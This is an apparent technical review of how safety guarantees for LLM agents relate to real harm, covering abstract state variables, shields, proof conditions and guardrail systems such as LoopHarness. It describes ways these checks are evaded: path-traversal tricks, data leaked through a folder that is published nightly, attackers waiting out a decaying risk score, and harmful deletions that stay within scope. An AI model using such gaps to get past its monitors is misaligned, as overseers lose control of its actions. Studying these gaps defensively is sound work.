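# Safety properties over abstract state variables and real-world harm from LLM agents

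## What a safety guarantee about an LLM agent is a guarantee of

A safety guarantee for an LLM agent is a claim that the agent will avoid situations its designers have labelled unsafe, supported by a proof, a statistical bound or a record of tests. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software passes parts of its output to other programs as commands and feeds the results back to it. Such agents write software, handle customer service and make payments, and some of their actions are irreversible. Many guarantees cover only a few variables that represent the agent's whole situation. How closely these guarantees relate to actual harm depends on how well the variables represent that situation.

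### The loop and its size

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model, a set of tools it can call, and an external environment, such as a database, that the tools read and change. The model receives a task in ordinary language and proposes a tool call. The tool runs and returns a reply, the model reads the reply and proposes another call, and this repeats until the model stops. The trajectory is the record of what the agent saw, said and did.

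*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes the same loop with two functions. A perception function turns the latest observation into a state $s_i$, and a policy function picks the next action $a_i = \Delta(u, s_i)$ from that state and the user's instruction $u$. In this notation, "state" means the agent's own picture of its situation, built from tool replies. The concrete state is much wider and includes the full situation of the agent and everything it can affect, whether or not anyone records it.

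Suppose a firm gives an agent the job of deleting outdated files from a shared folder of 40 files. The agent can list the files, inspect one, delete one, or halt and hand the job to a person, and it may make up to 100 tool calls. Each file is either present or gone, so the folder alone has $2^{40}$ possible configurations, about 1.1 trillion. This count leaves out what the files contain, which colleague needs one of them tomorrow, and what else is on the server. The text that the model has read also grows with every call. Baheri and Wei (2026) call this transcript "an unbounded object" in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, which treats the LLM as a control engineer would treat an opaque controller. Nobody can check every such situation, and any log covers only a tiny fraction of them.

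So designers keep a few variables and drop the rest. The values of those variables make up the abstract state. For the file-deleting agent there are three:

- $p$, the number of files processed so far (progress);
- $r$, which is 1 if the agent has acted outside the folder and 0 otherwise (risk);
- $b$, the number of tool calls left (resources).

The abstract state $(12, 0, 71)$ means that the agent has dealt with 12 files, has stayed inside the folder and has 71 calls left. There are 41 × 2 × 101 = 8,282 such states, and an ordinary computer can go through all of them.

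### From situation to variables

The abstraction map assigns an abstract state to each concrete state or to each transcript. In the example, it is a small program that reads the log of tool calls, counts the files dealt with, sets $r$ to 1 if any call touched a path outside the folder, and subtracts the number of calls from 100. The map's input matters. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025), a system that predicts violations while an agent runs, uses the underlying state of the agent and its environment. Baheri and Wei use the transcript, so only what passed through a prompt, a call or a reply can affect the abstract state.

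Both maps produce lists of predicates, which are yes/no facts about the situation, such as "write access is held". The variable $r$ is a predicate. AgentSpec, which lets users write rules for agents, has predicates such as `is_destructive_cmd`, which is true when the agent is about to run a destructive command, such as one that removes files. Counts such as $p$ and $b$ are not predicates, but a designer can turn them into predicates such as "fewer than five calls left".

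The unsafe set contains the abstract states that the designer has labelled as harmful. For the file agent, let it be every state with $r = 1$. A safety property requires that the agent never reach the unsafe set, or reach it with at most a stated probability. ProbGuard expresses the strict version as $\mathbf{AG}\,\neg\mathit{unsafe}$, which means that no state in any possible execution is unsafe.

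"Safety" has a narrow meaning here. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) summarizes a safety specification as "something bad should never happen". Formally, every execution that violates the specification does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can undo the violation. "The water level never falls below 1 litre" is therefore a safety property even if an empty tank would harm nobody.

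Predicting whether the agent will reach the unsafe set requires a transition model, which specifies which abstract states can follow which, and with what probability. Suppose the file agent is in state $(12, 0, 71)$ and tries to delete a file inside the folder. The model might assign a 98% chance to $(13, 0, 70)$ and a 2% chance to $(12, 0, 70)$, which is the result if someone has locked the file.

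A shield is a filter between agent and environment that permits only certain actions in each abstract state. Here it could block every delete call whose path lies outside the folder. Alshiekh and colleagues built shields for agents that learn by trial and error, well before LLM agents existed, and one of their examples shows why a shield needs a transition model. A hot-water tank holds 100 litres. Water enters at up to 2 litres a second while a valve is open, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Their shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow can add 6 more. Opening it at 94 litres does no immediate damage, but the valve may still have to stay open when the tank is about to overflow.

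### Two sentences and the links between them

With these terms in place, it is possible to write down two sentences that readers (and sometimes authors) easily take for one another:

1. No unsafe abstract state is reached.
2. Nobody is harmed.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, summarize their system's results as "perfect safety (100% conformance, 0% harm)". Conformance concerns whether tool calls followed the written rules, while harm concerns what happened to people. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, draw a related distinction between specifications over a system's inputs and outputs and specifications over its inputs and outcomes. They argue that verifying the second kind requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.

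Five links connect sentence 1 to sentence 2, and each can fail while the others hold.

Someone first has to decide which abstract states count as unsafe. ProbGuard assumes that domain experts do this. In the example, removing an empty temporary file outside the folder puts the agent in an unsafe state even though no one is harmed, so the label produces a false alarm. Labels also vary with the setting. AgentSpec points out that a hospital may regard automatic changes to medication doses as unsafe while a research lab permits them. Someone also has to turn the requirement into a formula. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which LLMs translated planning tasks from ordinary language into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

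The map can also compute a variable incorrectly. Suppose it sets $r$ by checking whether a path begins with the name of the shared folder. The path `shared/../payroll` passes that check but leads outside the folder, so the agent can delete a payroll file while $r$ stays at 0. Baheri and Wei state that the recorded action or the predicates must capture every argument that matters, and they give a file path as an example.

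Predicted changes can be wrong even when the variables are right. The designer of the file agent may assume that inspecting a file never alters $r$. If opening one old spreadsheet runs a macro that writes to another folder, a correct map will show $r = 1$ afterwards, even though the transition model had ruled out such a run. He et al. explicitly make an assumption of this type. Their proofs use tool contracts, which list what each tool requires and returns, and they assume that the contracts describe the tools faithfully. If a tool's result breaks its contract during a run, their system aborts because the earlier verification can no longer be trusted.

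Omitted facts are those that no variable records. Suppose one of the 40 files is the only copy of a signed contract. The agent deletes it, inside the folder and within budget, and the state moves from $(12, 0, 71)$ to $(13, 0, 70)$ exactly as predicted. This is missed harm, meaning damage in the world while the abstract state counts as safe. Dalrymple and colleagues try to exclude such cases by definition. They call a system "guaranteed safe" only if the world model covers all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification. But if the specification mentions only $r$, the loss of the contract is not relevant to it, so the definition does not exclude this case.

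The last link is the assumed environment. The file agent's designer may have assumed that nobody else touches the folder during the job. If a colleague saves a new version of a file after the agent inspects it but before the agent deletes it, the agent destroys live work because its check is out of date. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield by solving a game between the system and its environment, and they count the game as won by the system whenever the environment does something that the abstraction excludes. They do this because the system only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction, so the proof doesn't cover any others. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, likewise hold that when an agent runs outside the conditions for which it was certified, all later guarantees lapse,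 whatever the agent is physically able to do.

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, gives exact conditions under which safety in abstract states implies safety in concrete ones. These conditions mainly concern how the abstract variables are computed and how they are predicted to change.

### Proof, bound and test record

The word "guarantee" covers claims of different strengths. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes systems that are certain to meet their specification from systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability. Dalrymple and colleagues use a finer scale of eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee through ad hoc tests and automated attacks up to sound bounds and human-readable proofs. Bensalem and colleagues use "guarantee" only for probabilistic contracts, which state that if an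 assumption about the inputs holds, then a property holds with at least a given probability. When assessing harm, it is useful to ask what each claim ranges over.

A logical proof covers every execution that the formal model allows. In work by He and colleagues, the LLM writes a plan before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph in which each step may make a call and each branch has a condition. A program then works through the graph, keeping a formula that describes all the values the plan's variables could have at each point. Before each tool call, it checks that the formula implies the tool's requirements, and after the call it adds the guarantees in the tool's contract to the formula. At every end point, it checks the policy rules for all paths that lead there.

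In one of their examples, an airline plan cancels any reservation made within the past 24 hours, but the policy also requires a check that no flight on the booking has already been flown. The plan lacks that check, so the verifier rejects it before any call goes out. The verifier treats a path that would occur once in a million runs the same as the usual one. For the file agent, a proof would show that $r$ stays at 0 for every sequence of calls that the shield permits and every reply that the tool contracts permit.

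In a test on airline tasks with a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, 3 of 68 planning rounds failed to produce a verified plan within the allowed retries. The LLM may also stray from a verified plan while carrying it out. He and colleagues therefore add a monitor that checks each call against the rules as the LLM makes it and blocks violations.

A probability bound ranges over possible runs weighted by their chance, and often over several other things besides. The main result of Baheri and Wei has this form:

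$$\Pr_{\text{logs}}\Big[\ \sup_{\pi}\ \Pr\big(\exists\, t \le T:\ s_t \in S_u\big)\ \le\ \varepsilon\ \Big]\ \ \ge\ \ 1-\delta$$

Here $S_u$ is the unsafe set, $T$ is the largest number of tool calls in a task, and $\pi$ runs over all controllers that obey the shield, including any LLM installed later. The inner probability, at most $\varepsilon$, is the chance that a given run ends up in the unsafe set. The outer probability covers the chance, at most $\delta$, that the logs used to estimate the transition model are misleading enough to make the bound wrong. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ for the file agent, then its chance of acting outside the folder within 100 calls is at most 1%, whichever model is used with the shield, and the procedure that produced this bound gives a wrong one at most 5% of the time. The guarantee is conditional on the paper's assumptions, including that,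 given the current abstract state and action, the earlier history provides no further information about the next abstract state.

An observed rate describes only the runs that took place. AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents in its authors' tests. Soteria reports no rule violations on 207 tasks with each of four models, where the best competing method reached 93% conformance. Conformance here means agreement with the formulas that the monitor enforces, so a working monitor should produce no violations. The result is good evidence that the software does what it should, but weak evidence about anything the formulas leave out. Its authors also report correcting some wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing the results.

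Generalizing from past runs to future ones also requires assuming that the future runs will resemble the past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. One may infer that its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles, though a conventional 95% limit would be looser, at about three per million. If human drivers then start to behave more aggressively around such cars, the inference may no longer hold. The same arithmetic applies to agents. Baheri and Wei saw no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 sandbox episodes with seven controllers. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with an unsafe-outcome rate of up to about 0.3% in further episodes drawn independently from the same mix.

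Safety results also depend on whether they count actions or tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In the same runs, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers stress that this is a single study that needs replication.

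## When safety in the abstract state implies safety in the concrete state

In *Model Checking and Abstraction*, Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) verified a processor circuit with more than $10^{1300}$ reachable states by searching a much smaller abstract model. They also proved a theorem about when a result for the abstract model holds for the circuit. For safety properties, the theorem reduces to a short argument. It extends to an agent behind a shield if we add a condition on what the shield reads while the agent runs.

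### Three conditions and a proof

Let $\alpha$ map each concrete state $c$ to its abstract state $\alpha(c)$. Let $H$ be the set of harmful concrete states and $S_u$ the unsafe set. (Treating harm as a feature of a single state is a simplification, since some definitions compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened.) Each step is either an action by the agent or a change caused by something else, such as a colleague, a scheduled program or a power cut. The shield can block only the agent's actions.

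Three conditions are sufficient:

- Labelling: every harmful concrete state maps into the unsafe set. If $c \in H$, then $\alpha(c) \in S_u$.
- Transitions: the model contains a counterpart of every possible starting state and every real step. If the world can move from $c$ to $c'$, through an action or any other event, then the model allows the same action or event to lead from $\alpha(c)$ to $\alpha(c')$.
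- Readings: whenever the shield makes a decision in concrete state $c$, the value it reads is the true one, $\alpha(c)$.

If a search of the shielded model finds no way to reach $S_u$, then the world never enters $H$. The proof shows, by induction on the number of steps, that the world's abstract state is always one that the shielded model can reach.

The model, run with the shield, can reach $\alpha(c_t)$ for every $t$, by induction. The transition condition gives this at the start. Now assume it holds for $c_t$, and let the world move to $c_{t+1}$. If the agent caused the move, the shield permitted that action for the value it read. That value was $\alpha(c_t)$ by the reading condition, so the shield permits the same action at the same point in the model. If something else caused the move, the shield doesn't affect it in the world or in the model. In both cases the transition condition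 puts the step from $\alpha(c_t)$ to $\alpha(c_{t+1})$ into the model, so the model can reach $\alpha(c_{t+1})$ too. Therefore $\alpha(c_t)$ is never in $S_u$, and by the labelling condition $c_t$ is never in $H$.

Clarke and colleagues prove the central step, a lemma that every path through the concrete system maps to a path through the abstract one. Their paper has no reading condition because its abstract values exist only inside the verification program, and the finished circuit never uses them.

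The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A system can still be safe when its model omits a real step, provided that step leads only to harmless states. But the proof no longer applies, so any confidence in the system's safety needs another basis.

### Breaking one condition at a time

Suppose a folder holds one file, which may have a backup elsewhere. The concrete state is two digits. The first is 1 if the file exists, and the second is 1 if the backup exists. Harm means state 00, where both are gone. The abstract state is the same two digits, so the map loses no information relevant to harm. The agent's only action is to delete the file, and the shield permits this only after it reads that the backup exists. In the model, nothing but this action changes the state.

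The job may start in state 11 or state 10. Deletion leads from 11 to 01, and the shield blocks deletion in 10. The model never reaches 00, so under the three conditions at least one copy always survives.

Suppose only the labelling condition fails. Restoring a backup takes a week, and a colleague needs the file for a court hearing tomorrow. State 01 is then harmful too, but the designer labelled only 00 as unsafe. The agent deletes the file, and the colleague does not have it for the hearing, even though every prediction and reading was correct.

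A nightly program that removes old backups breaks only the transition condition. The agent deletes the file on Monday afternoon, which changes the state from 11 to 01, and that night the program removes the backup, which changes it to 00. The labels were correct and each reading was accurate when the shield took it, but the model did not include the transition from 01 to 00.

To see how the reading condition can fail, suppose the backup disk failed before the job began, so the job starts in state 10. The shield uses last week's catalogue, which still gives the state as 11, and permits the deletion. The file is lost even though the labels and the transition model are correct. A better sensor would have prevented this loss, but not the other two.

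### Extra behaviour and missing behaviour

The transition condition requires the model to contain every real step, but it also allows steps that never happen. A model that includes at least everything the system can do is an over-approximation. Clarke and colleagues define the smallest model that satisfies the condition and show that the transfer result still holds when steps or starting states are added to it. In practice they often have to use a larger model, because computing the smallest one takes too much time or memory.

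The general theory of such approximations comes from Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, who brought apparently unrelated techniques of program analysis into one framework. It uses a pair of maps. The abstraction map $\alpha$ turns a set of concrete states into the set of their abstract states. The concretisation map $\gamma$ goes the other way and returns every concrete state that an abstract state could stand for. For a set $X$ of concrete states and a set $Y$ of abstract states, the two maps satisfy

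$$\alpha(X) \subseteq Y \iff X \subseteq \gamma(Y)$$

Setting $Y = \alpha(X)$ gives $X \subseteq \gamma(\alpha(X))$. Abstracting a set and then concretising the result never loses a state, but it usually adds some.

In this notation the labelling condition is $H \subseteq \gamma(S_u)$. A designer who calls an abstract state $s$ safe therefore claims that every member of $\gamma(s)$ is harmless. For the agent with 40 files, $\gamma(12, 0, 71)$ covers about 5.6 billion possible sets of 12 files that the agent has dealt with, even ignoring differences in the files' contents and in who needs them.

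The added states cause false alarms. Suppose a program sets $y$ equal to $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and then computes $z = x - y$. An analysis that records only the range of each variable gives $z$ a range of −1 to 1, although $z$ is always 0. A warning that $z$ may be negative would be false, but the analysis would never miss a case in which $z$ was negative.

Nobody can avoid this trade-off in general. In his overview page *Abstract Interpretation*, Patrick Cousot writes that unsound tools are easy to design, sound tools that always finish are much harder, and complete tools are impossible. He adds that tools with very few or no false alarms exist for particular families of programs and properties.

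Over-approximation also restricts which properties transfer. Clarke and colleagues prove their result for properties that must hold on all paths. A claim that some path exists may be true in the model only because of a step that the real system lacks. For example, "a person can always still stop the agent" may hold in the model because the stop command works there, even though a busy server fails to process it. The designer could instead require that, on every path, the agent makes at most two more calls after a stop command.

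### Two hundred files, three of them in use

Suppose the agent works in a permitted folder of 200 files, three of which feed a monthly payroll job and have no backup. The agent deletes 20 files at random. The variables and shield are the same as for the 40-file agent. The agent never leaves the folder, so $r$ stays at 0 and the model correctly gives probability 0 of an unsafe state.

The chance that payroll loses at least one of its files is

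$$1-\frac{\binom{197}{20}}{\binom{200}{20}} \;=\; 1-\frac{180\cdot 179\cdot 178}{200\cdot 199\cdot 198}\;\approx\; 0.272$$

The fraction is the share of 20-file selections that miss all three payroll files. About 27% of jobs therefore end in harm, while the probability of harm in the model is 0. The transition and reading conditions both hold. The labelling condition fails because the designer labelled the state with 20 files processed and $r = 0$ safe, although over a quarter of the selections it represents are harmful.

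The 27% also depends on the agent picking files at random. An agent told to remove outdated files will favour those that nobody has edited for months, and a table that a program reads once a month may be one of them. An agent intent on damage could delete all three payroll files every time and still keep $r$ at 0. A bound that covers every possible controller, such as the one by Baheri and Wei, therefore does not limit this harm if the labels omit it.

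Suppose the designer records whether each file is "used elsewhere" and adds a variable $u$ that becomes 1 once the agent has deleted such a file. The unsafe set now includes every state with $u = 1$. If the shield is unchanged, the chance of losing a payroll file is 27.2% in both the model and the world. If the shield blocks deletion of files marked as used elsewhere, the agent picks its 20 from the other 197, and the chance falls to 0 in both. A person may then have to review three files.

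This works only as well as the check it relies on. Suppose the check searches program code for file names, but the payroll job constructs one of its three file names from the current date. The check then finds only the other two. If the agent picks 20 of the remaining 198 files to delete, the chance that it deletes the unrecognised payroll file is 20/198, or about 10%. The model still gives a probability of 0, which is wrong this time because the reading condition fails.

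Finally, suppose the agent's tools cannot detect which files other programs use, perhaps because those programs run on another department's server. After even one deletion, the abstract state includes a case in which payroll has lost a file. Sound labelling must then label every state that follows a deletion unsafe, so the shield has to forbid all deletions. This protects 3 files but also blocks deletion of the other 197, so the agent cannot do its job.

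A designer could instead accept a small probability of harm. If exactly 3 files are in use and the agent picks at random, three deletions carry a 4.5% chance of harm and four carry 5.9%, so a 5% limit allows three. But someone has to establish both that exactly 3 files are in use and that the agent picks at random, and the probabilistic version of the transition condition is more demanding than the logical one. Changing the situation is often easier. For example, the system could copy every file to secure storage before deleting it, which makes the deletion harmless as long as somebody restores the file before payroll runs.

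### What refinement repairs

Where coarse variables cause false alarms, a program can add detail only where it is needed. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) automated this. To check a safety property, the program starts with a coarse abstract model and searches it for a path to an unsafe state. If there is no such path, the program reports that the system is safe. If there is one, the program checks whether any run of the concrete system follows it. If one does, the program reports a real fault. Otherwise, the path is a false alarm, and the program splits one of the abstract states on it and searches again.

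One example has 12 concrete states, numbered 1 to 12 and grouped in threes. The search finds an abstract path through all four groups, and the program then checks that path against the concrete states. The system can start in 1, 2 or 3 and go on to 4, 5 or 6, but in the third group it can reach only 9, which has no step into the last group. The abstract model includes such a step because state 7, in the same group as 9, has one, but the system can never reach 7. Once the program puts 7 and 9 into different groups, the false alarm disappears.

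The method works on large designs. After three refinements, it found a previously unknown bug in a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers. Two existing verification programs had failed to handle this processor.

The same procedure, applied to the 200-file agent with its original three variables, finds no path to $r = 1$ in its first search, so it reports "safe" and stops. It never adds the variable "used elsewhere", because it refines the abstraction only when it finds an abstract path to an unsafe state, and a harm that the variables miss produces no such path.

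In their work on verifying circuits, Clarke and colleagues prove a theorem that requires concrete states with the same abstract state to agree on every condition in the specification. They build their first abstraction from the yes/no conditions in the program text and the specification. Concrete states that differ on any of these conditions get different abstract states, so the labels are sound from the start.

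Building the first abstraction and retracing paths both require a formal description of the concrete system. For a circuit, the design is that description. For the file agent, the description would have to cover the folder, the payroll job and everybody who uses either. If someone had written such a description, and the specification mentioned payroll, the method would track the payroll files from the first round. Refinement cannot discover a harm that appears in neither the description nor the specification. A failed payroll run would reveal the harm and prompt the designer to add the missing variable, but only after the file was lost.

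### Properties that hold vacuously

A property may also pass because the situation it covers never arises in the model. For example, if the shield forbids every deletion, the rule "whenever the agent deletes a file used elsewhere, it has first made a backup" holds, and it would still hold if any other condition replaced "made a backup". A property holds vacuously if part of it can be replaced with anything without changing the verdict.

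An automatic check can therefore strengthen the property, here to "the agent never deletes a file used elsewhere", and test whether it still passes. Purandare and Somenzi write in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* that properties that pass this way often signal problems in the model, its environment or the properties themselves. IBM researchers in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites later studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem.

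The backup rule can pass vacuously because the shield works as intended and blocks the deletion of files used elsewhere. It can also pass vacuously because a programmer forgot to connect the variable, so that it stays at 0 for every file and payroll is at risk. The check produces the same result in both cases, so a person has to find out which case applies.

A specification can also be so weak that a useless system satisfies it. Clarke and colleagues (1994) verified a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. Their specification required each multiplication to end with either the right result or a signal that the result was too large. A circuit that always gave the signal would have passed, so they added requirements based on the number of binary digits in the two factors. If the digit counts add up to 16 or less, the circuit must not give the signal, and if they add up to 18 or more, it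 must. If they add up to 17, the result may or may not be too large. Similarly, an agent that hands every job back to a person satisfies any rule about actions it must never take.

These checks cover only properties that somebody wrote down. In the 200-file case, the rule against leaving the folder passes a vacuity test because the shield blocks real attempts to leave, but no such test would draw attention to payroll.

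### The state space of a "provably secure" guardrail

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the strongest recent claims for this approach. It treats the LLM itself as an attacker that knows the rules and can plan over many steps, and reports that no attack succeeded. How much protection the guardrail offers depends on what its state space and rules cover.

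Under their system the agent never acts directly. It fills in a fixed form that names an action and its parameters, and a parser translates the form into a logical formula. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of constraints has a solution, then tests the combination

$$C = s \wedge [\![j]\!] \wedge \Phi_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $s$ is the current abstract state, $[\![j]\!]$ is the formula for the proposed action $j$, and $\Phi_{\text{safe}}$ is a set of axioms, which are safety rules written by people. The system allows the action if the constraints have a solution and blocks it otherwise. The main theorem is that every state the system reaches satisfies the axioms, and the proof is by induction on the number of steps.

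In the payment test, the state consists of three numbers: the total paid out so far, the daily limit and the agent's privilege level. It starts at $(0, 500, 1)$. The first axiom keeps the total at or below the limit. The second allows the limit to differ from 500 only at privilege level 10 or above. Suppose the agent has paid out 450 and proposes to pay another 100. The total would then be 550, but the first axiom caps it at 500, so the solver finds no solution.

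The guardrail, which keeps a running total of payments, classified every run correctly with all five LLMs. An access-control system that examined each call separately was only 50% accurate with four of the five, because it did not detect large payments split into small ones.

But none of the three numbers records who receives the money. A payment of 400 to a fraudster leads to $(400, 500, 1)$, which satisfies both axioms, so the guardrail permits it. It would also permit paying the same invoice twice, as long as the total stays within the limit. The test includes neither case, since every attack in it is an attempt to break one of the two axioms. The perfect score is evidence that the solver enforces the axioms.

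Wu and colleagues call their abstraction "deliberately lossy but sufficient" for preserving everything critical to safety. This claim is the labelling condition, and they assert it without proof. Their theorem assumes the transition condition, namely that a real action does what its formula describes and has no side effects outside the model. They also assume that the LLM cannot alter the state variables or the axioms. This rules out tampering by the LLM, but a state variable can still be wrong if the payment system reports an out-of-date total.

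The paper also assumes that each action has exactly one outcome in the abstract state. This assumption is needed because the solver checks only whether the axioms allow some outcome of the action, whereas safety requires that they allow every possible outcome. A single outcome is hard to guarantee when the abstraction is lossy. Suppose a transfer of 100 times out, and the bank's software may or may not send it again. The total then rises by 100 or by 200. If the formula allows for both results, the solver accepts the transfer as long as one of them stays within the limit.

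In the second test, an agent tries to smuggle confidential data out of a company network over 12 rounds. The state records the network zone, whether the session has read confidential data, and the privilege level. The agent reads the data in round 6, and from then on an axiom prevents its session from moving to the public internet. After several failed attempts, the agent gives up. The proof shows that the session can never move to the public zone while it carries confidential data. But if the session could also write to an internal folder that another program publishes on the web every night, the data would get out without any change in the session's zone, and no axiom would be violated.

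The authors acknowledge that the method's main limitation is that its axioms may be incomplete. Their verifier proves that no action violates the axioms, but if they have left out an important rule, an agent can exploit the gap while complying with all the others. They recommend the method for protecting a small number of rights that people can list in full, and advise against it for broad business rules. A spending cap suits the method well because the payment system already tracks the total and the rule needs little interpretation. A rule such as "pay only genuine invoices" would need a variable for whether an invoice is genuine, and some way to determine its value.

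## Progress, risk and remaining budget as state variables

Some harm builds up over a run without any single action looking dangerous, as with the split payments that Wu, Zhang and colleagues caught with a running total. *DreamGuard* (2026), which also screens actions before they run, explains more generally that an action can look benign at its own step and still contribute to a hazardous outcome because of what came before it. Checking only the end of a run is not enough either. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proves that a rule which accepts or rejects a run on the score of its final answer does not control the risk from earlier searches and tool calls.

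Running totals help with both problems and are easy to audit. Anyone who has the log and the update rule can recompute a total and trace a dispute about it to individual entries. Those entries may come from a fixed rule, a log, a second model acting as judge, or the agent's own report. How well the total reflects harm depends mostly on which of these sources is used.

### Evidence of attack that does not fade

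*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work unattended through many rounds towards one goal. In each round, the agent picks up work items from a source such as an issue tracker, carries them out, stores what it learned and decides whether to continue. Common safeguards reset every round. If an attack has an independent 5% chance of succeeding in each round, the chance of at least one success exceeds one half after 14 rounds, since $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$. The paper adds that independence often fails in practice, because a fixed rule blocks the same attack every time.

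Their system, LoopHarness, carries a risk score $R$ from one round to the next:

$$R_i = \max(r_i,\ \lambda_i R_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the strongest evidence of an attack in round $i$. The factor $\lambda_i$ is a constant below 1 until a rule detects a breach of the loop's own requirements, such as altered memory or the return of rejected work. After that, $\lambda_i$ is 1 and the score $R$ can no longer fall. $R$ keeps a maximum rather than a sum, although the paper calls it a "cumulant", so three rounds with evidence of 0.3 leave it at 0.3 or less.

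Both rules and models supply $r_i$. It is the highest of several values, including a suspicion score for items from untrusted sources, a model's diagnosis of suspicious tool calls, the result of a memory check and the verdict of an arbiter that combines rules with a second model. $r_i$ deliberately excludes the size of an action's effects, because an authorised deletion can have a large effect without suggesting an attack. So $R$ measures evidence of attack, and it can stay at 0 when an agent destroys a needed file by mistake.

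One experiment isolates the effect of carrying the score forward. Evidence of strength 0.8 appears in an early round, followed by some quiet rounds and then a task that LoopHarness permits only while $R$ is below 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and no latch, the score falls to 0.56 after one quiet round and to 0.392 after two, so an attacker only has to wait. In 200 attack episodes per setting, the attack succeeded in 0% after one quiet round and in 97% after two. It never succeeded when the breach fixed $\lambda$ at 1. Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that memory across rounds matters.

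When an attacker's only aim was to trip the latch, LoopHarness left at least one task unfinished in every episode, and the tested version has no procedure for clearing the score. Stopping partway through a task, such as a payroll run, can also do harm.

### A bound on the number of unauthorised actions

LoopHarness also counts an irreversible action, such as a transfer, sent email or deletion, against a budget $B$ if the action fails an authorisation check or comes with evidence of an attack. The check uses four recorded facts: whether the action has a valid permission token, lies inside the declared scope, comes from a source with the authority to request it, and falls under the terms of the task. The agent must stop once the total reaches $B$.

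Let $U$ be the number of irreversible actions in a run that the operator would not have authorised, and let $m$ be the most irreversible actions that can occur in one round. Some unauthorised actions pass the four-part check anyway. Let $\delta$ be the lowest chance, whatever the history, that the arbiter catches a round containing one of them. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[U] \ \le\ (B + m - 1) + \frac{m}{\delta}$$

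The first term covers actions that fail the check. LoopHarness tests the budget after every work item, so the charges are at most $B - 1$ at the last test before the halt, and at most $m$ more actions can follow. The second term covers actions that pass. Each round with a passing action has at least a $\delta$ chance of ending the run, so on average there are at most $1/\delta$ such rounds, with up to $m$ actions in each. With $B = 3$, $m = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the bound is 4 + 4 = 8, regardless of the run's length. If $\delta$ is 0.1 instead, the bound is 4 + 20 = 24.

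The theorem assumes that every irreversible call passes through one gate, that nothing can lower the counter, and that $\delta$ is above zero. Nobody has measured $\delta$. The paper tests 18 variants of an adaptive attack, and against the worst of them the defences countered 50.8% of attempts. The paper notes that this figure does not estimate $\delta$, because the attempts were not limited to actions that pass the check.

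This matters for the agent that deletes three payroll files from its permitted folder. Each deletion passes the check because it has a token, a valid scope and a legitimate source, but it belongs in the second term because the operator would never have approved it. If no record available to the arbiter refers to payroll, the arbiter's chance of detecting the deletion may be zero, which would make the bound infinite. Wu, Jia and colleagues describe such remaining actions as the gap between declared scope and what the operator intended. They rightly say that operators can shrink this gap by tightening the scope, but an operator must first know about the payroll job to do that here.

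The bound also counts actions regardless of their consequences. A transfer of $5 and a transfer of $5 million each count as one. The file agent's budget of 100 tool calls has the same defect, since a single call that deletes a whole folder counts as one. A separate limit on the damage from each action would fix this. For example, if no transfer can exceed $500, a bound of 8 unauthorised transfers caps the expected loss from them at $4,000.

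Even the count can be wrong, because LoopHarness infers irreversibility from tool names and treats any tool whose name starts with a reading verb as read-only. If a tool called `read_mail` downloaded messages and then deleted them from the server, those deletions would not be counted.

In the main test, an attack succeeded if it broke one of five requirements that LoopHarness is designed to enforce, such as not running a finished item twice. On tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of simulated environments, 0.1% of 1,000 attacks succeeded against LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% against simpler configurations. LoopHarness still completed 96.9% of the matching tasks that contained no attack. Each family of attacks targeted one component, and removing that component raised the success rate by 96.0 to 97.5 percentage points. The test therefore mainly confirms that LoopHarness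 enforces those requirements. A second test is closer to harm, because the attacker tried to get a marked piece of data into an irreversible call. On tasks not used for tuning, LoopHarness cut the success rate from 6.2% to 0 in runs of 10 and 20 rounds. Both tests used one agent model and one random seed.

### A running cost and a shared budget

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, do add things up. Their system, TAS, gives every step a cost and subtracts it from a budget that the whole run shares:

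$$C_{t+1} = C_t + \text{cost}_{t+1}, \qquad B_t = B - C_t$$

In the main experiments $B$ is 20. Before a step, TAS draws 200 possible outputs for the proposed action, computes the cost of each, and takes a weighted average of the 11 highest costs. If that average is no more than the remaining budget $B_t$, the step goes ahead. Otherwise, TAS cancels the step and asks for a different action. After repeated failures (three, for example), it ends the run with a fixed safe reply. TAS uses only the highest costs because most steps have a cost near zero, so an ordinary average would hide a rare disaster.

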